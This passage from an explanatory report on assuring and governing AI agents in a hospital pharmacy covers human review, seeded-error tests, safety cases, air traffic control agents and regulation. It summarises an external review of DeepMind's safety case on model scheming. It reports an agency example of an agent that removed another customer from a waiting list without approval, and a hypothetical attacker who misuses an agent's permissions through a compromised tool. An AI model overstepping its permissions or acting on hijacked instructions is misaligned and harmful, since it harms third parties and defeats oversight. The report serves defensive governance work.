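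Having the agent state the counter-evidence and the missing information deals with omissions more directly. But an agent that overlooks a weight will also leave it out of its list of counter-evidence, so an ordinary program should fill in part of the file. For every enoxaparin order, the program could list each weight from the past week, who recorded it and how, whatever the agent concluded. It could also flag missing data, such as "no kidney result in the past 48 hours". This proposal rests mainly on design reasoning, and the hospital should test whether its pharmacists read the list.

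Training alone looks weak, given how much flawed advice affected physicians who had just finished a 20-hour course.

Seeded errors measure how many mistakes the reviewer catches, though they don't prevent mistakes by themselves. The hospital plants files with known faults among the real ones and records what the pharmacist does. Airport security does the same with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In the pharmacy, software has to block every seeded order, whatever the pharmacist decides, and reveal the test straight afterwards. Seeded files also keep errors frequent enough that the pharmacist expects them.

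Small tests measure the catch rate imprecisely. If a pharmacist team catches 12 of 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If it catches 60 of 100, the range is 50% to 70%. Seeding two files a day would produce 100 results in 50 days. High-risk files need their own count, and seeding one a week would take almost five months to produce 20 results. The seeded errors must also resemble the agent's real ones. A misplaced decimal point is easy to plant but also easy to notice, so a file that omits the measured weight is a better test of whether pharmacists would catch the agent's real errors.

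None of this can work unless each reviewer's workload is limited. At two minutes per file, one pharmacist can review all 200 files in 6 hours and 40 minutes. At six minutes, the hospital needs about three pharmacists. In the 2025 Nairobi study, visits with the tool took over three minutes longer, and *AI Consilium* describes a second trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but needed more time. These studies don't support a hospital's expectation of better decisions in a third of the review time.

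It could instead let the agent release 140 routine substitutions within limits and give the other 60 orders six minutes each, which also takes six hours. If the agent gets one substitution in 200 wrong, 0.7 wrong orders a day would reach the wards without prior review. The longer reviews of the other orders may justify that risk for tablets but would not come close to justifying it for insulin.

### What evidence decision preparation requires

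A hospital should first test the agent's files without a reviewer. To check completeness, two pharmacists read the original record without seeing the agent's file and list the facts that could change the decision. The hospital then counts the files that lack at least one of these facts. The average share of facts included can hide how many files are incomplete. If the agent includes each of eight such facts 97% of the time, and omissions are independent, only 78% of its files are complete.

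Faithfulness means that every statement in the file matches its source. Reviewers must open the sources to check this, because a real citation may be irrelevant. In the dermatology study, physicians judged that only 60.6% of the sources supported the assistant's answer. An incomplete file can be perfectly faithful, as the first enoxaparin file nearly was, so the hospital needs results for both completeness and faithfulness.

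A framing test presents the same facts to pharmacists in different ways. One group sees the file with its recommendation, another sees it without, and a third sees the opposite recommendation or the options in reverse order. If many decisions differ between the groups, the presentation is influencing them. The test should use simulated orders because some of its recommendations are deliberately wrong. The software can also record which sources pharmacists open. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* reports a more detailed measurement, from a trial in which each pharmacist checked 200 medicines, half of them with AI help, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

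The hospital then tests the joint decision. It randomly assigns comparable orders to a pharmacist working alone or a pharmacist with the agent's file, and also records what the agent would have done alone. A panel judges the results using the whole record, without knowing who decided. The comparison should include pharmacists' own error rate, because they make mistakes too. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* notes that dispensing errors can exceed 1%.

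The hospital needs about 585 orders in each of the two groups, or 1,170 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 5% to 2%. It needs more if the results vary between pharmacists. The hospital sees about 1,170 stopped orders in six days, but only four high-risk orders a day, so the same test on high-risk orders would take almost ten months. Simulated cases therefore have to supply much of the evidence.

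If pharmacists with the file do worse than pharmacists alone, the hospital shouldn't use the agent for that class of order, however much time it saves. If they do better than pharmacists alone but worse than the agent, the file helps, but the pharmacists are overturning more of the agent's right answers than its wrong ones. The hospital then has to change the review before it counts the pharmacist as a safeguard, even if the law requires a person to sign.

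## How is the evidence assembled into a case for deployment?

Suppose the hospital now has 3,000 graded substitutions, results on a set of hard cases and a measured catch rate for its pharmacists. It still has to decide what the agent may do. An assurance case sets out why the results justify that decision. Engineers usually call it a safety case when a failure could injure or kill people.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

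*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual structure of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is an established fact, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of sub-claims, supports the claim. The people writing the case keep dividing the main claim into sub-claims until they can support each one directly with evidence.

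A usable claim specifies the version of the system, its task, its setting, its authority level and the risk the hospital accepts. A claim like "the agent is safe" is too vague to support or refute. The case also lists the assumptions behind the argument and the doubts people have raised. A doubt that would make a claim fail is called a defeater, and nobody can rely on the claim until someone has answered that doubt. A doubt that nobody can fully remove may stay in the case if the hospital has assessed the remaining risk and accepted it in writing.

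The UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Aviation and rail also use them. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked makers of infusion pumps to submit them (*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, 2018). In these industries, engineers usually design a system to a precise specification, and the same input gives the same output. But developers discover much of what a language model can do only after training it, and Lee and colleagues point out that its supplier may later change it without giving the system owner any say.

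Researchers at the University of York have written two methods for such systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers the machine-learning component. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment, and each includes a standard argument for developers to complete. Developers start from the safety requirements of the whole system and translate them into requirements they can test in a model. For example, a car may have to recognise pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. For the model, this becomes a requirement that the boxes it draws around people in an image are at most 10% larger than necessary. In the pharmacy, "no patient receives a dose based on a guessed weight" could become "every file lists all recorded weights and how staff obtained them".

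AMLAS mainly covers models that a developer trains once on labelled examples. A hospital that rents a language model can't inspect the model's training data, so it can't complete the data and training stages itself. It can still use the guidance on requirements, under which developers should take account of independent safeguards and of how people oversee the model, including their automation bias. A dose-checking program would then reduce what the hospital has to prove about the model, while a pharmacist's review would reduce it only to the extent that the pharmacist actually catches errors.

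The other method, SACE, suits the pharmacy better because it covers the whole system and its surroundings. York issued the current version, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, in July 2026. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE as an eight-stage method for complex but known operating conditions. Some exceptions don't fit that description because nobody foresaw them, but the hospital can restrict the agent to kinds of exception it has listed and tested.

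### A fragment of the pharmacy's case

The top claim might read as follows.

*On this hospital's adult wards, version 3.2 of the agent may change and release orders that stopped only because of stock, within set limits and subject to later audit. For high-risk medicines, it may only prepare files for a pharmacist. At most 1 in 1,000 of its substitutions will be wrong. Pharmacists using its files will make no more wrong decisions on high-risk orders than pharmacists working without them.*

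"Version 3.2" means a particular model, prompt and set of tools. If 140 of the 200 stopped orders are routine substitutions and four are for high-risk medicines, the claim doesn't cover the other 56. Pharmacists handle those orders as before until the hospital extends the case to cover them.

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 still allows one wrong substitution a week, so the hospital has to explain why it accepts that. The AMLAS guidance suggests basing such limits on the performance of an existing system, on published standards or on the views of people who know the setting. The natural comparison is the pharmacists' error rate on substitutions, which the hospital would have to measure.

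| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Permissions: the agent cannot change or release an order for a high-risk medicine | Access settings, and attempts to release a test order for every medicine on the high-risk list |
| Sorting: the agent receives an order for substitution only if stock is the sole reason it stopped | A check of old orders against their recorded reasons, and test orders with two reasons |
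| Substitutions: at most 1 in 1,000 is wrong | About 3,000 independent orders in shadow mode without an error, with a second pharmacist regrading a sample |
| Files: pharmacists do no worse with them than without them | Completeness checks against the full record, seeded errors, and a randomised comparison on simulated orders |
| Changes: nobody can alter the model, prompt or tools without the pharmacy knowing | The supplier's contract, the version log, and a trial in which somebody makes an unannounced change |

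The argument is that the agent can cause a wrong dose only through a substitution or a file. Permissions and sorting keep each order on the right route, and the evidence on substitutions and files shows that the harm from each is limited. Change control keeps the test results relevant to the version in use. The case assumes that the high-risk list is complete. It also records that the agent may delay orders or interrupt nurses even when every dose is right, which remains a doubt.

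Suppose a reviewer asks what happens when the pharmacy runs out of enoxaparin syringes. The order stops because of stock, but the medicine is high-risk. The ordering system grants the agent permission to release an order based on why the order stopped, and the testers used only high-risk orders that had stopped because of their dose. The agent might therefore be able to substitute another anticoagulant and release the order.

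This doubt defeats the sub-claim about permissions, and with it the top claim. The 3,000 clean substitutions don't help if none of them was for a high-risk medicine. The hospital could answer the doubt by making the software check the medicine before it checks the reason for the stop. Testers would then mark each high-risk medicine as out of stock and try again to release it. The doubt, the change and the new results go into the case, so that nobody later reverses the order of the checks without knowing why the order matters.

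### A worked case from air traffic control

In Project Bluebird, the UK air navigation company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter are developing agents that propose clearances, such as instructions to turn or climb. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a worked case study of one of these agents. The agent is a neural network with about 8,300 parameters, far fewer than a language model has, and it learned by trial and error in a simulator. It would recommend clearances in one sector of the London Area Control Centre. A controller would accept, change or reject each one and give all instructions to pilots, while a safety officer monitored the trial.

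This trial has not taken place. The case study calls it a "plausible near-future scenario", and the agent remains in simulation. The case study also describes the agent as already qualified under Machine Basic Training, an assessment based on the NATS course for trainee controllers. The published results don't support that. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two other agents, neither of which passed. Whether the case study's agent should take this assessment at all is one of the case study's own discussion questions.

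The qualification process is still a useful model for the pharmacy. It tests agents such as Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon, which searches for efficient flight paths. Agents can practise on about 30 simulator exercises from the trainee course, but the exam exercises stay hidden. In the exam, an instructor watches three 30-minute simulations, grades the agent on four skills and writes down the reasons. A certified assessor then reads the reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in all four to pass.

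| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

According to the assessors' comments, both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart. They still failed on safety because trainees must also leave aircraft on paths that stay safe if the controller gives no further instructions. The assessor noted six occasions when Hawk did not do this. A test that counted only the times aircraft came too close would have missed the problem. A pharmacy assessor could similarly fail an agent whose doses were all correct if it never checked where the patients' weights came from.

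Carvell and colleagues also tested whether graders agreed with one another. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by trainees and agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect (Kendall's W), well above chance, and they agreed as closely about agents as about trainees. But the agreement was imperfect, and three exercises are a small sample. Hawk's second exam also appears to have reused the three exercises from its first. Its developers had read the assessor's comments between the two exams, so part of the improvement may be specific to those exercises.

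Even a pass would not justify a live trial by itself. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) explains that the course takes human trainees about five months and only qualifies them for more advanced training. The agents' version leaves out radio communication and human factors. The case study's agent also trained on complete, clean data, while live radar and flight plans can be late or incomplete.

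The case study's top claim, on explainability, is that controllers, developers and regulators should each understand the agent's behaviour well enough to do their jobs. The study suggests supporting this claim with an analysis of the priorities the agent learned, tests of whether explanations overload controllers, software that detects unfamiliar traffic, and clear authority to halt the trial.

However, an agent can be easy to understand and still perform badly. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, showed controllers which aircraft the agents Hawk and Falcon were taking into account. This helped the controllers find mistakes. In one case, Hawk was guarding against one aircraft catching up with another, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling.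 Evidence of explainability can therefore support a safety case, but it isn't enough on its own.

A system closer to live use in the United States has a narrower task. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration will try out software that advises traffic managers on routes and schedules, starting at three airports around Washington. Controllers will still keep the aircraft apart. The head of the software's maker has told critics that a person makes every decision. In an assurance case, the value of that person's review would be a sub-claim that needs its own evidence.

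### What reviewers found missing from DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. In April 2026, six outside reviewers published their assessment, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do, but found several gaps when they compared the case with what established safety-critical industries expect.

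| Missing item | What the reviewers could not establish | What the pharmacy would need |
|---|---|---|
| System definition | Whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools, memory and safeguards | The model, prompt, tools, record systems and the people who review or stop the agent |
| Description of the setting | Whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees | The wards, users and classes of order |
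| Criticality classification | How strict the evidence had to be, given the possible harm | Separate requirements for tablet substitutions and anticoagulants |
| Risk target and remaining risk | How much risk was acceptable and how much was left after safeguards | An acceptable error rate for each class, and an estimate of the errors that get past review |
| Operational upkeep | Which measurable changes would make the case invalid | A list of changes that trigger a new assessment |

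For an operational agent, the system definition is probably the most important of these, because what an agent can do depends heavily on its tools and permissions. The same model is far more dangerous if it can release insulin. The reviewers had to draw their own diagram of DeepMind's system. The diagram has eleven components and includes the people who assign the system's tasks, check its output and can take it offline.

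Criticality depends on how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it, and whether anyone can still prevent it. A wrong anticoagulant injection is severe and irreversible. The pharmacy handles far more tablet substitutions, but a mistake is usually less severe and a nurse may notice it before giving the tablet. The hospital should therefore require stronger evidence for the four high-risk orders than for the 140 substitutions.

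Keeping the case up to date is also more urgent for an agent in daily use. DeepMind's case covered "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but it did not link this limit to measurable conditions. A hospital needs to know on the day of a change whether its case still holds. DeepMind's case also did not define "severe harm", but this is less of a problem for a hospital, which can describe harm by what happens to patients.

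DeepMind may have had some of the missing documents without publishing them, and the reviewers had little contact with the company. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to approve deployment or had written it as research. If it was research, judging it by the standards of a deployment decision is harsh, but the list of gaps is still a sound checklist for a hospital.

### Criticisms, and what the answers cost

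In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that serve only to approve a conclusion already reached.

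Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage people to look for evidence that a system is safe, because that is what they have to show. She proposed that they try to show it is unsafe instead. A supplier eager to sell the pharmacy agent might test thousands of tablet substitutions and never try an out-of-stock anticoagulant.

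DeepMind's reviewers followed Leveson's advice. They recommend that reviewers work out how a system could cause harm before reading the developer's analysis. They also wrote counter-cases, structured arguments that the evidence does not justify deployment. In the pharmacy, a pharmacist from another hospital could spend a week trying to get the agent to release insulin.

Reviewers need access, time and experience as well as independence. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, who also failed to check it properly. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewing assurance cases is still mostly manual, and proposes having language models do part of the work with people still involved.

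Four person-months is roughly 600 working hours. If the agent saves six minutes on each of 140 substitutions, it saves 14 hours a day and would make up the hours spent on a review of that size in about six weeks. For the four high-risk orders, the agent could save at most 24 minutes a day, so making up the same hours would take more than four years. The hospital would need to justify that review by better decisions, or share the cost with other hospitals that use the same agent. It could also ask for the system definition and hazard analysis first, and reject a poor case before starting a full review. The DeepMind team says it might have done this with closer contact, because it found many of the problems at the first reading.

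The criticism that nobody has shown safety cases to reduce accidents is harder to answer. Leveson found little evidence in 2011 on whether they do. Industries that use safety cases also have strict regulators and report their incidents, so the effect of the cases is difficult to isolate. Feakins and colleagues add that the success of safety cases in nuclear power would be a poor reason to use them for AI unless developers also adopted the methods behind them, such as analysing hazards from the start of development.

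Feakins and colleagues also discuss Greenblatt's objection that developers of advanced AI should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of making safety cases. They reply that developing a safety case properly is a way to collect evidence about risks throughout a system's life. The DeepMind review gives this reply some support, because outsiders could identify specific weaknesses in a published argument. This makes safety cases useful for finding bad reasoning, a more modest benefit than preventing accidents. A short case that guides the pharmacy's testing is easier to justify than a long one that takes pharmacists away from that testing.

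Cases also go out of date. Feakins and colleagues note that as early as 2008 the safety researcher Tim Kelly was criticising "shelf-ware", cases that people write once and then ignore. They describe a proper safety case as one that engineers maintain from early development until they retire the system. *ACCESS* (2024) argues for moving some assurance work from development into operation. Lee and colleagues propose software that adds new test and monitoring results to the case, with independent checks and a registry of approved versions.

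The pharmacy could begin with a list that links each kind of change to the sub-claims it affects.

| Change | What the hospital has to re-examine |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Substitutions and files, and sorting if the agent does any of it |
| The hospital adds a medicine to the high-risk list | Permissions and sorting |
| The hospital moves weights to a new field in the record | Files |
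| The hospital wants to use the agent on a children's ward | The top claim and every sub-claim |

Even with this list, evaluating a new model takes a lot of time. At 140 substitutions a day, collecting 3,000 shadow cases takes about three weeks. If a pharmacist needs two minutes to grade each one, grading adds 100 hours of work, not counting the time to retest the high-risk files. Comparing the new version with the old one can reduce the grading if the supplier keeps the old model available long enough.

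Software can update the count of error-free cases, but a person still has to judge whether a new fact defeats a claim. On the day the enoxaparin syringes ran out, the count would still have shown 3,000 substitutions without an error.

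## What must an organisation be able to do before it deploys such an agent?

Somebody at the hospital has to notice that the missing syringes have undermined the case for the agent, and needs the authority to stop the agent that afternoon. Testing the agent can't show whether the hospital has such a person, or whether staff can reach them. Both depend on the maturity of the hospital's governance, which consultants and auditors often grade with a maturity model.

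### Maturity models, from software to agents

A maturity model describes stages in how well an organisation does a kind of work, and the signs by which an assessor can recognise each stage. The best-known example is the Capability Maturity Model for software, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed from the late 1980s. The US Department of Defense funded the work because it wanted to know which contractors were likely to deliver working software. The table gives the model's five levels, with an invented pharmacy equivalent for each.

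| Level | In software development | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Results depend on individual effort | One pharmacist set up the agent, and only she knows how to switch it off |
| Repeatable | Projects follow plans and can repeat earlier successes | The pharmacy tests each new version as it tested the last one |
| Defined | The whole organisation follows a documented process | Every department with an agent uses the same approval and shutdown procedures |
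| Managed | The organisation measures its processes and products | The hospital knows how long a shutdown takes and how many errors its reviewers catch |
| Optimising | The organisation uses these measurements to improve | Pharmacists get more time per file after missing too many planted errors |

Suppliers of AI systems are more likely to mention two newer documents. One is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary guidance that divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST doesn't certify anybody against it, so a supplier that claims to follow the framework is relying on its own assessment.

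ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An independent body can audit an organisation and certify that its management system meets the standard, within a stated scope. The certificate doesn't cover the accuracy of any particular agent. If its scope is the supplier's development office, it also provides no evidence about the hospital using the agent, such as whether someone there will answer the phone.

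The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance, has produced a maturity model for AI agents. It has seven dimensions and comes with a self-assessment. The alliance released it as a draft in 2026, so a hospital can use it as a list of topics but shouldn't treat it as a settled standard in a contract.

Self-assessment is weak evidence. A manager who has read the shutdown procedure may honestly tick the box for it even if the night staff have never seen it.

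### Do mature organisations have fewer failures?

The best evidence comes from software development. In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (2000), Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter studied 30 products from one large IT firm. Products developed with more mature processes had fewer defects. These processes took extra effort, but the firm saved more effort than they added by having fewer defects to repair.

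Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter analysed 7,545 defects from projects at a large software firm in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2012). Defects were less likely to be severe in projects with better processes. The benefit was larger for big or complex systems and smaller when the requirements were ambiguous, unclear or incomplete. The finding about requirements is discouraging for exception handling, since an exception is a case the rules don't settle.

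Both studies observed firms instead of assigning processes at random, so better managers may explain some of the difference. They also measured how firms wrote software, and supervising an agent that somebody else wrote is a different skill. No published study seems to show that a higher score on an AI maturity model leads to fewer failures in service.

Such a study would be possible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong substitutions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, researchers would need about 47,000 orders in each group. The pharmacy makes 140 routine substitutions a day, so it would reach that number in eleven months. But two hospitals differ in much more than maturity, so the researchers would need dozens of hospitals, and pharmacists would have to grade every order.

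Averaging can also hide a critical weakness. Suppose a maturity model scores seven dimensions from 1 to 5. One hospital gets 4 on six of them and 1 on the seventh, an average of 3.6. Another gets 3 on four dimensions and 4 on the other three, an average of 3.4. The first hospital looks slightly more mature, but if its 1 is for the ability to stop an agent, its good policies and training won't help once the agent starts releasing wrong orders.

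The original software model avoided this. A contractor reached a level only by satisfying every process area at that level and below, so one with superb testing but no version control stayed at the bottom. A hospital should likewise treat the most important abilities as hard gates, which are conditions an organisation must meet before it allows an action, however well it scores elsewhere.

### Seven abilities that somebody can check

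**Ownership.** One NZ requires every agent to have a named business owner, but this rule doesn't specify who does the daily work. In an example from MIT CISR, the chief financial officer was accountable for an agent that reconciled the company's accounts, while a finance specialist in the AI team looked after it from day to day. In the pharmacy, the chief pharmacist could answer for the agent and the pharmacist on duty could have the power to stop it. The duty pharmacist shouldn't need permission, because the chief pharmacist is asleep during the night shift and may be reluctant to stop the agent after promising the hospital savings.

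**Inventory.** The hospital needs a list of its agents, with the records each can read, the actions each can take and the accounts each uses. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, recommends regularly comparing such a list with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent that isn't on it. If the pharmacy lists three agents but the record system has five active agent accounts, nobody has decided what the other two may do.

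The organisation also needs to check permissions after deployment. The six agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only when it introduces the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from the agent's account.

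**Records.** For an order from last month, a pharmacist should be able to find out which version of the agent handled it, what the agent read and proposed, who approved the proposal, and what the patient received. An auditor can test this on randomly chosen cases. If 10% of records are incomplete, a sample of ten has a 65% chance of including at least one incomplete record, and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance. The agencies warn that logs of agents' activity are long and repetitive, which makes the important facts hard to find. They also recommend that agents have no permission to write to the logs.

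**Change control.** The hospital has to hear about changes before they happen, including changes at its supplier. Alexander Boyd, a lawyer quoted in PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*, points out that a supplier may switch models or add agents under a contract written before either existed. He recommends a clause that requires notice of material changes. Two weeks' notice would not give the pharmacy enough time to retest its substitutions, unless the old model stayed available.

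The organisation must be able to review the agent's work properly even when the usual reviewer is absent. The pharmacist who reviews the 60 orders a day that aren't routine substitutions spends six minutes on each. If the pharmacist is ill and a colleague has only two hours to spare, each order gets two minutes. The hospital therefore needs a second trained reviewer, or permission to let the queue grow. It can show that it has one of these with rosters and logged review times, but not with a policy requiring "appropriate human oversight".

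The organisation must be able to shut the agent down quickly. At 140 substitutions a day, the agent makes one about every ten minutes. If a fault makes every substitution wrong and the night staff take three hours to find somebody who can stop the agent, it releases 17 or 18 wrong orders. Stopping it within ten minutes limits this to one or two. The organisation should rehearse a shutdown and measure how long staff take to stop the agent, preferably on a weekend night without warning.

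Stopping the agent also leaves staff with 14 more hours of work a day, nearly two full shifts. A hospital that has reassigned the pharmacists who used to do this work can stop the agent but can't keep up with the orders afterwards, so its staff will hesitate to stop it. The rehearsal should therefore occasionally last at least a day, which also gives pharmacists some of the practice that Bainbridge wanted operators to have.

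**Learning from incidents.** In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that carried out its user's request partly by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. After reading about the case, a hospital pharmacy might check whether its own agent could free up scarce stock by cancelling another patient's order. To test whether the hospital learns from incidents, an auditor can pick a past one, ideally a near miss, and ask which test case, permission or instruction the hospital changed because of it.

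### Abilities needed at each authority level

The table matches these abilities to the five authority levels. Each level also requires everything in the rows above it. The table combines the six agencies' advice, the questions that bank supervisors ask and the evidence on human review. No regulator has issued it, and nobody has tested whether organisations that meet its requirements have fewer accidents.

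| Authority level | What the organisation must be able to do | Proof an auditor would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Name an owner, list the agent and its permissions, cut off its access, reconstruct a case, hear of supplier changes in advance and learn from incidents | The list compared with active accounts, 30 reconstructed cases, a demonstration of cutting off access, the supplier's contract, and one incident traced to a change |
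| Recommend | Staff the review at all hours, measure how many errors reviewers catch and retest after each change | Rosters, logged review times, results for seeded errors, and the retest from the latest model change |
| Act after approval | Make the software refuse any action that a person hasn't approved | A failed attempt to enter an order without approval, and an approved order traced to a named pharmacist |
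| Act within limits, subject to later audit | Enforce the limits outside the model, stop the agent at any hour, take back its work, recall recent orders and complete audits on time | A timed, unannounced shutdown at a weekend, a test recall, and the dates of the last 100 audits |
| Act alone | Detect errors without routine human checks, stop the agent automatically and obtain an outside evaluation | Planted faults with the time taken to detect them, a test of the automatic stop, and the evaluator's report |

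The first row applies even to an agent that only collects facts. The misleading enoxaparin file did harm by leaving out a weight, and an agent at the lowest authority level could make the same omission. A lower level limits what the agent can do by itself, but the organisation still needs to be able to reconstruct what the agent left out.

Small hospitals will find the fourth row the hardest to meet. A hospital with one pharmacist on duty at night can't stop the agent, recall its orders and take over its work while also supplying the wards. Such a hospital could let the agent act within limits on weekdays but only recommend at night, when the agent would be just as accurate but the hospital would be less able to deal with its mistakes.

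The table doesn't replace the assurance case, and completing it can become a formality, especially if the pharmacy prepares for the auditor's visit. Unannounced tests reduce that risk, and most of the tests in the table take minutes or hours.

### How cautious is the official advice?

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote in joint guidance of May 2026 that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the pharmacy's agent, because even a tablet substitution involves a patient's record.

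Other parts of the guidance are less strict. The agencies wrote it partly for operators of critical infrastructure, and they advise requiring a person's approval for actions that are hard to reverse or where mistakes would have serious consequences. This advice assumes that agents will sometimes be involved in such actions. The agencies conclude by recommending that organisations start with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and expand step by step. The strict sentence is therefore best read as a default that an organisation needs good evidence to depart from. NSA (2026), the American agency's own summary, repeats the advice to deploy agents incrementally but omits the strict sentence.

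The agencies also recommend prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until standards and evaluation methods mature. In the pharmacy, this could mean holding every substitution for 15 minutes before the ward receives it. Patients would wait slightly longer for routine tablets, but a pharmacist could cancel any substitution in that time. At 140 substitutions a day, only one or two orders would be on hold at once.

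This advice comes from security agencies, and much of it concerns attackers. The examples are mostly invented, and the agencies give no failure rates that would show which uses count as low risk. The practical measures are still useful against ordinary mistakes. For example, the agencies say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. This matters because an agent that has mistaken the first weight in the record for the correct one won't ask for help.

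Singapore's government takes a more encouraging approach. Its digital ministry, MDDI, presents its framework in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as a guide to deploying agents responsibly. Under the framework, as summarised in Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), organisations should assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and enable users to act responsibly.

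The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework also applies to organisations that use another company's agent, so a hospital can't treat the supplier's responsibility as a substitute for its own.

The framework also warns of automation bias towards systems that have worked well so far, according to Fintech News Singapore. Because of this bias, and because flawed advice affected even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial, the emphasis on users is the least reassuring of the framework's four parts. A hospital should train its pharmacists, but it should count that training as a safeguard only if they then catch more seeded errors.

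### What binding and supervisory rules demand

Some rules bind the organisation or its supplier, while others only indicate what a supervisor may ask them. The rules also differ in how they treat an agent that prepares decisions without acting on them.

| Rules | Legal force | Main evidence | An agent that only prepares decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding, mostly from December 2027 or August 2028 | Competent overseers, logs, performance data, incident reports | Sometimes exempt |
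| US law on clinical decision support software | Binding, with non-binding guidance on how to apply it | To stay outside device regulation, a basis for each recommendation that a professional can check | Often outside |
| US bank model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable | Validation and monitoring, for the models it covers | Outside, like agents that act |
| US framework for examiners of national banks, November 2026 | Creates no new requirements | Reconstructable records, tested controls, ways to suspend an agent and reverse its actions | Covered, with scrutiny according to risk |
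| European aviation guidance on AI, 2024 | Guidance, with binding rules in preparation | Assurance of data and training, and analysis of how people use the output | Covered if the guidance covers its type of AI |

#### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act concern high-risk systems. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can override them, stop them and understand their limits. Suppliers must also collect data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in service, which the Act calls post-market monitoring.

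Under the Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system (a deployer) must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. An inspector could ask a hospital for training records, logs and the name of the person who can override the agent. But the Act sets no general maximum error rate and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital could appoint a well-trained overseer and never discover that she fails to notice half of what the agent leaves out.

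These duties don't yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that need an outside safety assessment.

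The Act exempts some systems with a listed use if they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. One ground for the exemption is that the system only does preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people doesn't qualify. An agent that sorts a loan applicant's documents into folders may be exempt, but one that uses them to predict whether the applicant will repay is not.

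An agent that selects which documents the loan officer sees falls between these two. Its work appears preparatory, but it could settle the decision by leaving out one document. A supplier that relies on the exemption should therefore have to provide the results of completeness and framing tests, because a description of the agent's task doesn't show how much the agent influences decisions.

In the version of the Act adopted in 2024, this exemption doesn't cover medical devices. If the pharmacy's file-writing agent counted as a device that needs an outside assessment, it would have to meet the high-risk duties even if a pharmacist made every decision.

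#### US rules on clinical decision support

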